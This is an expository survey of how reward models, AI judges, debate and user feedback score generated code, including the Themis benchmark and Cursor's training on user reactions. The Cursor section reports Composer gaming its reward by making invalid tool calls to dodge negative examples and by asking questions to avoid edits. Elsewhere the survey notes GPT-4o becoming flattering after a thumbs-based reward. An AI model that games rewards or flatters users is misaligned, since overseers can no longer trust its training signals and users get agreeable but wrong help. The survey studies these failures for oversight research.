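The most revealing test asks a judge to explain what is wrong with an argument about whether a program is correct. In one set of 294 arguments, every argument reached the right verdict but gave faulty reasons. When Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this set, the best one succeeded 40% of the time. On the wider set, which also included arguments with wrong verdicts, the best score was 77%. A correct conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder to spot, as PRIME also found with solutions to science problems.

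On a similar set of 314 arguments, human experts agreed with the reference explanation only 26% of the time, so some of these cases may have no single clear error. A Claude model also judged whether two explanations described the same fault, which could favour certain writing styles. The 40% is therefore an uncertain measure of ability, but it shows how much is missed by counting only correct verdicts.

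### Voting after running the code

Running a program lets a rater see what it does instead of relying on someone else's account. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where a visitor asks for a program and two unnamed models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results side by side. The visitor can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code, then vote for one program, call it a tie, or say that both are bad.

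In one example, a visitor asked for a photo gallery. The code for both programs looked reasonable, but only one produced a working page with a neat grid of pictures. Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the visitor had exchanged at least two messages with the models and run the code. Some of these votes came from 15 volunteer programmers recruited for the project.

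The researchers didn't ask anyone to vote on the same programs without running them, so the votes don't show how often running the code changes people's minds or makes them more accurate.

The site also hides one kind of inefficiency, a program's slowness to produce a result. It shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that visitors don't favour whichever model answered first. A result that took 50 seconds would appear at the same moment as one that took a single second. Visitors might still notice a game that responds slowly while they play it. They could also rate efficiency separately, but this was optional, and the researchers admit that efficiency is hard to quantify.

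The researchers used the votes to build BigCodeReward, a test of how well AI judges predict human preferences. The judges picked the first program, the second or a tie, once from the code alone and once also with the results of running it, which could include text output and screenshots. The table gives the percentage of votes that each of six of the 15 models predicted correctly.

| AI judge | Code only | Code and results | Change in points |
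| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | +7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | +5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | +4.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the models improved and two got worse. The gains were often largest for programs that draw diagrams, where the picture is most of what the visitor wanted. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5% on these.

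Extra evidence helps only if the judge can interpret it, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute the losses to instability when models combine code with images and other results. The detailed scores are consistent with that explanation. InternVL3-78B fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web pages but improved from 50.7% to 54.5% on general problem solving, which usually involves less visual output.

Even at its best score, 66.2%, the judge disagreed with about a third of the votes. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in taste. Some may also arise because the judges saw only initial screenshots, while a visitor could discover that a button stopped working after the first click.

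### Arguments from both sides

Debate could help when neither a quick test nor a single critique settles the matter. In a debate over Programs B and C, one model could point out C's bug and the other how slow B is on long lists. The rater would then know about both problems but would still have to decide which mattered more.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, which is wrong in half the cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, who found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate is supposed to work better because attacking a false claim should be easier than defending it.

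In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 92 judgments. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it does not support the claim.

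AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. But Jain and colleagues included a single round of debate among the nine kinds of help they tested, showing raters one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This debate made no significant difference, either when the fact-checker had been right or when it had been wrong, and raters did significantly better with quotations alone. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments.

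Debate may also favour answers that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the next word in a document. The model may have good statistical grounds for one word but be unable to explain them. Training it to win debates could then lead it to choose a less likely word that is easier to defend. Similarly, an experienced programmer may correctly sense that a design will be hard to maintain but lose the debate to someone with a neater argument.

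These experiments measured whether debate leads people or models to the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a use closer to training, in which a weaker AI judge scores a stronger model's answer. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument. The critic doesn't have to argue for a side it considers false, so the set-up is more like a code review than a formal debate. The paper reports that this set-up helps the weaker judge. It also cites an earlier comparison of several oversight methods. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the model under review, but every method became less reliable as that model grew stronger.

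## How reward models and AI judges score efficiency, security and small errors

Having people rate every output in training is too slow and expensive, so developers usually have a reward model or an AI judge score the outputs instead. A slow or insecure program then gets less reward than a better one only if the scoring model scores it lower.

### From comparisons to scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each output a single number, r. It predicts that a rater will prefer output A to output B with probability

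P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability is 88%. If A scores 0.1 points higher, it is 52%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If raters pick A over B 88% of the time, the best fit scores A about 2 points higher than B, and if they split evenly, it scores them equally.

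Suppose that every training pair contains a working program and a broken one, as happens when developers label pairs by running tests. A fast program and a slow program that both work may each be paired with the same broken program, but never with each other. If both working programs score 3 and the broken one scores 0, the total loss for the two pairs is 0.097. Raising either working program's score to 5 while the other stays at 3 reduces the loss to 0.055, so these pairs don't train the model to score the fast program above the slow one.

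The two scores will still differ a little, because of what the model learned before this training or features that working programs in the data happen to share. GRPO can magnify such differences. Suppose eight attempts all work, and a reward model gives four of them 3.0 and the other four 3.1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had passed a test and half had failed. A pass/fail reward would have given all eight an advantage of zero. The way a reward model ranks working programs can therefore have a large effect on training even when the ranking is close to random.

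### A benchmark with five criteria

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) measured how good those guesses are. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. In each pair, one program is better on one of five criteria. About 4,800 pairs concern correctness, 1,309 execution efficiency (mostly running time), 289 memory use, 1,499 readability and maintainability, and 991 security.

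About 60% of the pairs come from existing datasets. These pairs include faster and slower solutions to programming-contest problems, correct programs and versions in which people planted bugs by hand, and vulnerable code and its repaired version.

The remaining pairs come from GitHub, where each commit records a change to a project's code. Paul and colleagues searched single-file commits for terms such as "speedup" or "memory leak" to find examples for each criterion, then trained small classifiers on the results to find more. They kept only changes that a reputable project had merged and not reversed, and had several language models discard any with mixed or unclear purposes. They treated the new version of each file as the better program and the old version as the worse one. A language model then wrote a task description that either version could plausibly answer.

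The commits are more like ordinary software than the contest problems are, but their labels are less certain. Language models read each commit and agreed that it made the code faster, whereas the running times of the contest pairs were measured.

A reward model scores each program separately and gets the pair right if it gives the better program the higher score. For models that output a number directly, guessing would get 50% of pairs right, since such scores rarely tie. The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of the models got right.

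| Reward model | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory | Readability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 53.9 | 52.7 | 47.1 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
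| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Paul and colleagues trained the last two as part of a family of six models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

### Whether existing models score at random

Paul and colleagues tested 45 existing models and concluded that they are largely unusable for criteria such as efficiency and security, where their scores are often purely random. AceCodeRM-32B's security scores are an example. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is close to random on everything, including correctness, so its results are only weak evidence of a problem specific to the other criteria.

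The claim is too strong for the better models. Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model not built for code, got 78.3% of the 991 security pairs right, and guessing would almost never get above 54%. It would still be a poor security check, since it scored the less secure program higher in more than a fifth of the pairs.

The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for execution efficiency. None of the 45 existing models got more than 67.1% of the efficiency pairs right, so even the best scored the slower program higher about a third of the time. The paper's overall averages obscure this weakness because more than half of the pairs concern correctness.

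One of the paper's experiments supports the argument about working and broken programs more directly. Paul and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on correctness pairs alone. Its accuracy was 90.3% on correctness but only 58.8% on execution efficiency. The same model trained on all five criteria reached 83.7% on efficiency.

The model trained only on correctness did much better on security, at 75.6%. Paul and colleagues suggest that other kinds of improvement often come with functional changes. For example, a fix that makes a program reject malformed input improves both correctness and security. Replacing Program B with Program A changes only the speed, so having learned about correctness doesn't help a model choose between them.

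A model's earlier training probably matters too. AceCodeRM and CodeScaler both come from projects that derived preferences from running code, yet CodeScaler-8B scored 73.3% on security while the larger AceCodeRM-32B scored 49.5%.

### Programs that are almost right

Reward models can also score high on correctness because the bugs are easy to detect. In one part of the benchmark, HumanEvalPack, people inserted bugs by hand into short solutions, and Athene-RM-70B got 98.9% of these pairs right. It got 56.8% on another part, which tests whether reward models can recognise programs that, like Program C, pass most but not all of their tests.

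This second part has only 37 pairs, all in Python. Random guessing would usually get between 13 and 24 of them right, so Athene's 21 is no evidence that it can tell the programs apart. Themis-RM-32B got 33, far above that range. It had been trained on this kind of mistake, through 2,896 pairs in which the rejected program passed most of its tests.

Some models did much worse than chance. UltraRM-13b got 6 of the 37 right, and Starling-RM-34B got 8. They fairly consistently gave the worse program the higher score, so training against them would reward that kind of mistake. Paul and colleagues don't investigate why, and 37 short programs are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere.

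Bugs in real projects were also harder for reward models to judge than planted ones. On the correctness pairs from GitHub, Athene-RM-70B scored 79.9% and AceCodeRM-32B scored 43.2%. Older benchmarks for reward models rely mostly on short, familiar problems like those in HumanEvalPack, so they wouldn't have revealed the difference.

### How much of Themis's lead comes from familiar data

Themis-RM-0.6B did better at scoring execution efficiency than existing models more than a hundred times its size, so the training data clearly matters. Paul and colleagues first trained their models on about 110,000 general preferences, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. But 126,586 of those pairs came from GitHub through the same process that produced much of the benchmark.

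The training commits come from different repositories than the test commits and date from before March 2019, while the test commits date from June 2019 or later. Training examples were also removed if their prompts shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt. These precautions guard against direct overlap, but the models may still have learned what the selection process favours, such as the kinds of changes that the language models approving them tend to accept.

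The benchmark's other sources make it possible to check.

| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Similar source in Themis's training data | Athene-RM-70B | Themis-RM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability, GitHub commits | 1,371 | Yes, same process | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Readability, NoFunEval | 128 | No | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Speed, Pie4Perf | 460 | Yes, training part of the same dataset | 63.0 | 82.8 |
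| Speed, ECCO | 399 | Yes, training part of the same dataset | 63.9 | 83.5 |
| Speed, EvalPerf | 212 | No | 74.5 | 86.3 |
| Security, GitHub commits | 769 | Yes, same process | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| Security, CodePrefBench | 173 | Partly, other synthetic security fixes | 80.9 | 96.0 |

The readability result is the most worrying. Themis-RM-32B judged 90.2% of the larger set of pairs from its own process correctly, but only 59.4% of the NoFunEval pairs. With 128 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. Both sets come from GitHub commits, but the NoFunEval changes were verified by CodeQL, a program that searches code for known faulty patterns, while Themis's own pairs depend on language models' opinions of style. Themis may have learned those opinions better than it learned maintainability, though the NoFunEval pairs may simply be harder, since Athene also did badly on them.

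The improvement in speed is more convincing. Themis leads Athene by about 20 points on the two datasets it partly trained on, and still leads by 12 on EvalPerf, which contains programs that language models wrote. Its lead on security is about as large on CodePrefBench as on the commits. So the training probably taught Themis something general about efficient and secure code, but the overall scores overstate how well this would carry over to unfamiliar projects.

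Comparing pairs is also easier than ranking a model's own attempts, and ranking is closer to what happens in training. Paul and colleagues collected 40 model-written solutions to each contest problem in a set, ran them to find the correct ones, and measured how well the reward models placed those in the top ten. On Python, Themis-RM-32B scored 97.4% and Athene-RM-70B only 29.3%, although Athene had judged 87.7% of the correctness pairs correctly. This test covers only correctness, and the paper doesn't report training a code-writing model on Themis's scores, so it's an open question whether such a model would write faster code or just code that Themis scores as faster.

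### Naming the criterion

Program B is slower than Program A, but some people may find its two plain loops easier to read. If equal numbers of training comparisons favour A for speed and B for readability, a reward model with one score per program fits them best by giving both programs the same score, which is wrong for both speed and readability.

The Themis models avoid this by taking a prompt that describes the criterion as part of their input, so the same program can get a different score for each criterion. The prompt for running time covers efficient algorithms, caching and unnecessary computation, and includes an instruction to score faster code higher. In training, 65% of the examples included a single criterion, 20% included all five, and 15% included none.

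Paul and colleagues removed parts of this method from the 8-billion-parameter model to see what each contributed.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | All pairs | Execution efficiency | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, criterion named at test time | 89.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| Same model, all criteria listed at test time | 88.2 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| No criteria in training or testing | 87.9 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
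| Trained on correctness pairs only | 78.6 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 77.1 | 70.0 | 62.4 |

Naming the criteria added 1.9 points overall and 4 points on readability. The paper describes this effect as markedly positive, and it is useful, but the training data had a much larger effect. Training on all five kinds of pair instead of correctness alone added about 25 points on execution efficiency. A developer can't get most of this benefit by asking an existing reward model about speed, unless the model has learned from comparisons that involve speed.

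Training on the criteria together also helped. Every model trained on a single criterion did worse on that criterion than the full model did, by 15 points for readability, although the full model also had more data.

Paul and colleagues also say that training on correctness carries over to the other criteria better than the reverse. Their raw scores don't clearly support this. The correctness model averaged 67% on the other four criteria, while the four models trained on those criteria averaged 75% on correctness. The correctness pairs may be easier, which would make the two averages hard to compare. But the correctness model also scored lower on execution efficiency than every other single-criterion model.

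Merging the five specialised models worked badly, probably because Bradley-Terry training determines only the score gaps within each set of comparisons. A gap of 2 could be large for one model and small for another. The same problem arises when a developer adds a speed score to a correctness score, because the training data doesn't establish how many points of speed are worth one point of correctness. Measured running times at least have units, and the section on speed and cost discusses rewards that use them.

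### Scores that depend on length

Reward models may also respond to features nobody intended to reward, and length is the best-known example. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which reward models learned to score longer responses higher even when the extra text didn't help. Other researchers found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were correct. In 2024, a common chat evaluation began to correct for length statistically, which brought its rankings closer to those from users' votes.

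The direction of this bias is now less predictable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote solutions to make them at least two or three times as long without changing the answer. The paper then checked whether each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was shorter and when it was longer.

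| Reward model | Right when the correct solution is short (%) | Right when the correct solution is long (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa shows the usual bias towards longer solutions. The other four models did better when the correct solution was short, so they seem to penalise length, in one case heavily enough to reduce accuracy to little better than chance. Correcting for length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct solution was long and barely changed it when the correct solution was short. The same correction left DeBERTa below 50% in both cases, which suggests that its scores had depended mostly on length.

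AI judges also vary in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose a longer, more complete response over one that had been cut short, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges showed almost no length bias on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. According to the paper, this result may not generalise, because the study used a single set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

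A bias for or against length can make a judge worse at scoring efficiency. Rewarding length encourages padded explanations, which are themselves inefficient, while penalising it may discourage a useful check for unusual inputs because the check adds lines. Neither bias helps a judge compare the running times of Programs A and B, because both programs are short.

### Scores too coarse to separate good programs

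An AI judge can consider criteria that a reward model never learned, because a developer can write them into the judge's instructions, but the judge still has to recognise the flaw. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight language models judge the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best one was often wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which reviews research on AI judges for code, reports that smaller and open models often accept incorrect code as correct.

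Judges have improved since then. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* reports a Cohen's κ of 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores don't separate efficiency or security from correctness, so they don't show whether judges have become equally good at noticing slow code.

Many judges also score in whole numbers, for example from 1 to 5, which can hide small differences. If Programs A and B both get a 4, the scores don't favor either one, even if the judge wrote in its explanation that one is faster. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all get a 4 produces no training signal.

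The Themis benchmark included some generative reward models, which write their scores as text. LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, got 84.2% of the planted bugs right but only 11.7% of the pairs in Pie4Perf and 6.9% of all the memory pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so scores this low probably mean that LMUnit gave both answers in most pairs the same score and that the benchmark counted ties as errors. Paul and colleagues attribute the low scores to the low resolution of text-based scoring. This doesn't affect every generative reward model, since one from NVIDIA got 66.8% on execution efficiency, about the same as Athene-RM-70B.

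AI judges may also rarely use the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), human raters scoring learners' essays gave one of the top two of five levels in 36.3% of their ratings, while three current language models each did so in at most 4.2%. If judges treat good programs the same way, most of those programs will get the same middling score.

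Asking the judge to compare two outputs directly avoids many ties, but their order can then affect the result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two outputs were swapped. The paper also found that stronger judges were less sensitive to how fine the scoring scale was.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

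Developers sometimes use several judges and take a majority vote. As with human raters, this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 80% when they always err on the same items.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much the mistakes of different AI judges overlap. They compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which humans had also rated. The texts included essays, dialogue, chemistry answers and health advice, but the study did not focus on code.

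The researchers took the 12 errors in which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these errors, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. If the models' errors were independent of Jev's, 50.3% of the verdicts would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts matched, compared with 47.9% expected by chance.

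Larger and more expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, so using a better judge didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't solve it either, as no jury was significantly more accurate than its best single judge.

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human ratings. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters had disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. But the judges also repeated errors on texts where the raters were unanimous, and Rao and Callison-Burch could not determine how much each explanation contributed to the errors.

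Other studies have also found strongly correlated errors. Under a standard statistical formula, the votes of n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is about two, which matches the result in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of repeated votes from Qwen3 models on one benchmark. At 0.95, nine votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Mixing models from different families helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

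Earlier work by Verga and colleagues (2024) favoured panels of small, diverse judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* points out that this work compared the panel with the average judge. A panel can beat the average judge and still do worse than its best judge, because weaker judges that make the same mistake can outvote the best one.

Giving the panel more information may not be enough. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that supplying the nine judges with correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap caused by their correlated errors. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and sends risky approvals to a separate check against evidence instead of relying on the vote.

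For code, the separate check can be a test run. A test with the right input would expose the bug in Program C even if all nine judges had approved the program, but this only helps if the test result can overrule the vote.

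## What users' reactions reveal about quality

Users can run into flaws that paid raters had no chance to see, but often only after the company training the model has stopped recording their reactions. How much the company learns from users therefore depends on what it records and when.

### What users do, and when

Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs up or a written complaint. Companies also collect implicit feedback by using software to infer an output's quality from the user's behaviour.

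RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an example from code completion, in which an editor suggests the next piece of code and the user presses Tab to accept it. If the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, or edits something else first, the software reports a rejection. Ten seconds is enough time to decide whether a short suggestion looks right, but hardly enough to run it.

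Users don't always formally accept what a chat assistant or coding agent produces, so companies also look at what the user writes next and what happens to the code.

| Reaction | When software can record it | Flaws that may have shown by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting or ignoring a suggestion | Within seconds | Code that looks wrong |
| Interrupting an agent | While it works | An agent doing the wrong task |
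| Correcting it or complaining in the next message | Often within an hour | Errors in a first trial |
| Pressing thumbs up or down | When the user chooses, usually soon after reading | Errors in a first trial |
| Undoing or editing the code | As soon as the user changes it | Problems in building on the code |
| Committing the code (saving it to the project's history) | Minutes to days later | Failures in the project's own tests |
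| Keeping the code | After a period the company chooses | Failures in ordinary use |
| Abandoning the tool | Weeks or months later | Repeated disappointments |

Later signals can reflect flaws that take time to appear, but they are harder to interpret. Users may delete sound code because their plans changed, or keep bad code because nobody has looked at it again.

### Flaws that surface too late

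Suppose a program doesn't check for unusual input, and this has a 2% chance of causing a visible problem on any given day. The chance that the flaw shows up within t days is 1 − 0.98^t.

| Feedback window | Share of such flaws that surface in time |
| --- | --- |
| One hour | 0.08% |
| One day | 2% |
| 30 days | 45% |
| 90 days | 84% |

Users also reject sound code for reasons unrelated to its quality. If they reject 10% of all code for such reasons, with a one-day window they reject 10% of sound programs and 11.8% of flawed ones, so the average reward differs by only 0.018. With a 30-day window, the difference grows to 0.41.

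A company with many users can detect even the smaller gap, since a few thousand outputs of each kind are enough to tell 10% from 11.8%. But the flaw may also make the code more attractive at first, because code without the check is shorter and quicker to read. If this lowers the rejection rate by 3 points, the flawed code will be rejected less often than correct code in the one-day window, and collecting more reactions will only make the company more confident in the wrong result.

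The calculation assumes the same risk every day, but the risk from slow code can grow with its input. At a hundred million comparisons a second, Program B takes 0.005 seconds on a list of 1,000 numbers. If the list grows by 10% a month, it reaches 10,000 numbers after about two years, and the program still needs only half a second. The program reaches the 50-second delay after about four years. A database query that reads every row of a growing table can go unnoticed in the same way.

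### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published two accounts of how it trains models on users' behaviour. The results in both are the company's own claims. The first is about Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is

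0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when users would accept it more than 25% of the time. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model jumps to other places in the code.

The simplified reward doesn't depend on what the code does after the user presses Tab. A suggestion with a hidden bug that 60% of users accept earns 0.35 on average, while a correct but odd-looking suggestion that only 20% accept earns −0.05, so the model learns to withhold the correct one.

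Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the gain would then come from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This spares programmers interruptions, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

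The training method also favours quick reactions. Cursor estimates how to change the model using suggestions made by the current version, so after each update it has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Training a coding agent on its users

The second account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), describes how Cursor updates Composer, its model for coding agents, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on benchmarks and releases it if the results aren't noticeably worse.

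In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. An edit can persist because nobody has found its bug. Cursor doesn't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, how common each outcome was before, or how uncertain the changes are.

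Composer twice learned to game the reward. In one case, it exploited the way Cursor handled tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

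In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

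Both tricks raised the model's average reward when an edit was likely to fail. For example, if a successful edit scores 1, a failed one scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average. A discarded attempt or a question scores 0.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible when a model avoids the task, because the user can see that the work hasn't been done. But a user who accepts Program C can't report its bug until the bug causes a visible problem.

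Most users respond within an hour of an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. In the example above, only about one flaw in 1,200 would show up in that time. The researchers expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. That should reveal more errors, although users would still be judging the work before they had used it much. But if feedback were collected after 30 days, with the model updated every five hours, it would concern a model 144 versions old.

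### Thumbs, tone and agreeable answers

Users rarely give explicit ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google programmers and the company's internal coding assistant. The programmers gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns.

The researchers tried to get more feedback from the tone of the programmers' messages. A language model rated the tone of each message after the first in a conversation, which the researchers treated as a reaction to the assistant's previous answer. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, giving more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs in 75% of all cases and 85% of the negative ones.

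The language model often classified pasted error messages as complaints, so the researchers removed them from messages it had rated negative and had the remaining text rated again. This makes sense for measuring tone, since the error may be the problem the user originally wanted help with. But an error message can be much better evidence of a flaw than an irritated remark, and a calm user who pastes one would count as neutral.

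Programmers who sent more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). Nam and colleagues acknowledge that tone reflects what users believe about an answer, and that a user may be satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

Training on such satisfaction can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. A user who likes hearing that a bad plan is good has no reason to press thumbs down. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

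### What programmers accept and what they keep

Acceptance also depends heavily on who sees the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 programmers at a large technology company. The programmer's and the project's past acceptance rates differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions, but the suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code did not.

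They then trained a small neural network on 12 features: seven about the programmer's history, four about the project's history, and one for the editor version. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network correctly predicted whether a suggestion was accepted 92.2% of the time, without any information about the suggested code.

Quality may still matter. The editor version was the most useful feature, and it may partly reflect how good the suggestions were, since the company said that newer versions tended to come with newer models. The researchers didn't measure whether the suggested code was correct, fast or secure. But their result suggests that much of the variation in an acceptance reward comes from differences between users and projects.

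*SWE-chat* follows code further, to the point where programmers commit it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built the dataset from almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents in public projects whose programmers had agreed to share their logs. In the September 2026 version, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit. People deleted most of the rest before committing. The figure was 44.3% in the April release, but the later version has more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so agents may not have improved that much.

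In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% including interruptions. This is far above the 7% of negative turns at Google, partly because a correction can be polite. Pushback also doesn't always mean that the output was bad. The user may be adding a detail they forgot to mention, and an AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

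Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, which searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. They compared sessions by how much of the committed code the agent had written, which was more than 99% in "vibe coding" sessions.

| Type of session | Agent's code that survived | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human wrote all committed code | Not applicable | 0.12 |
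| Human and agent both wrote code | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 0.47 |

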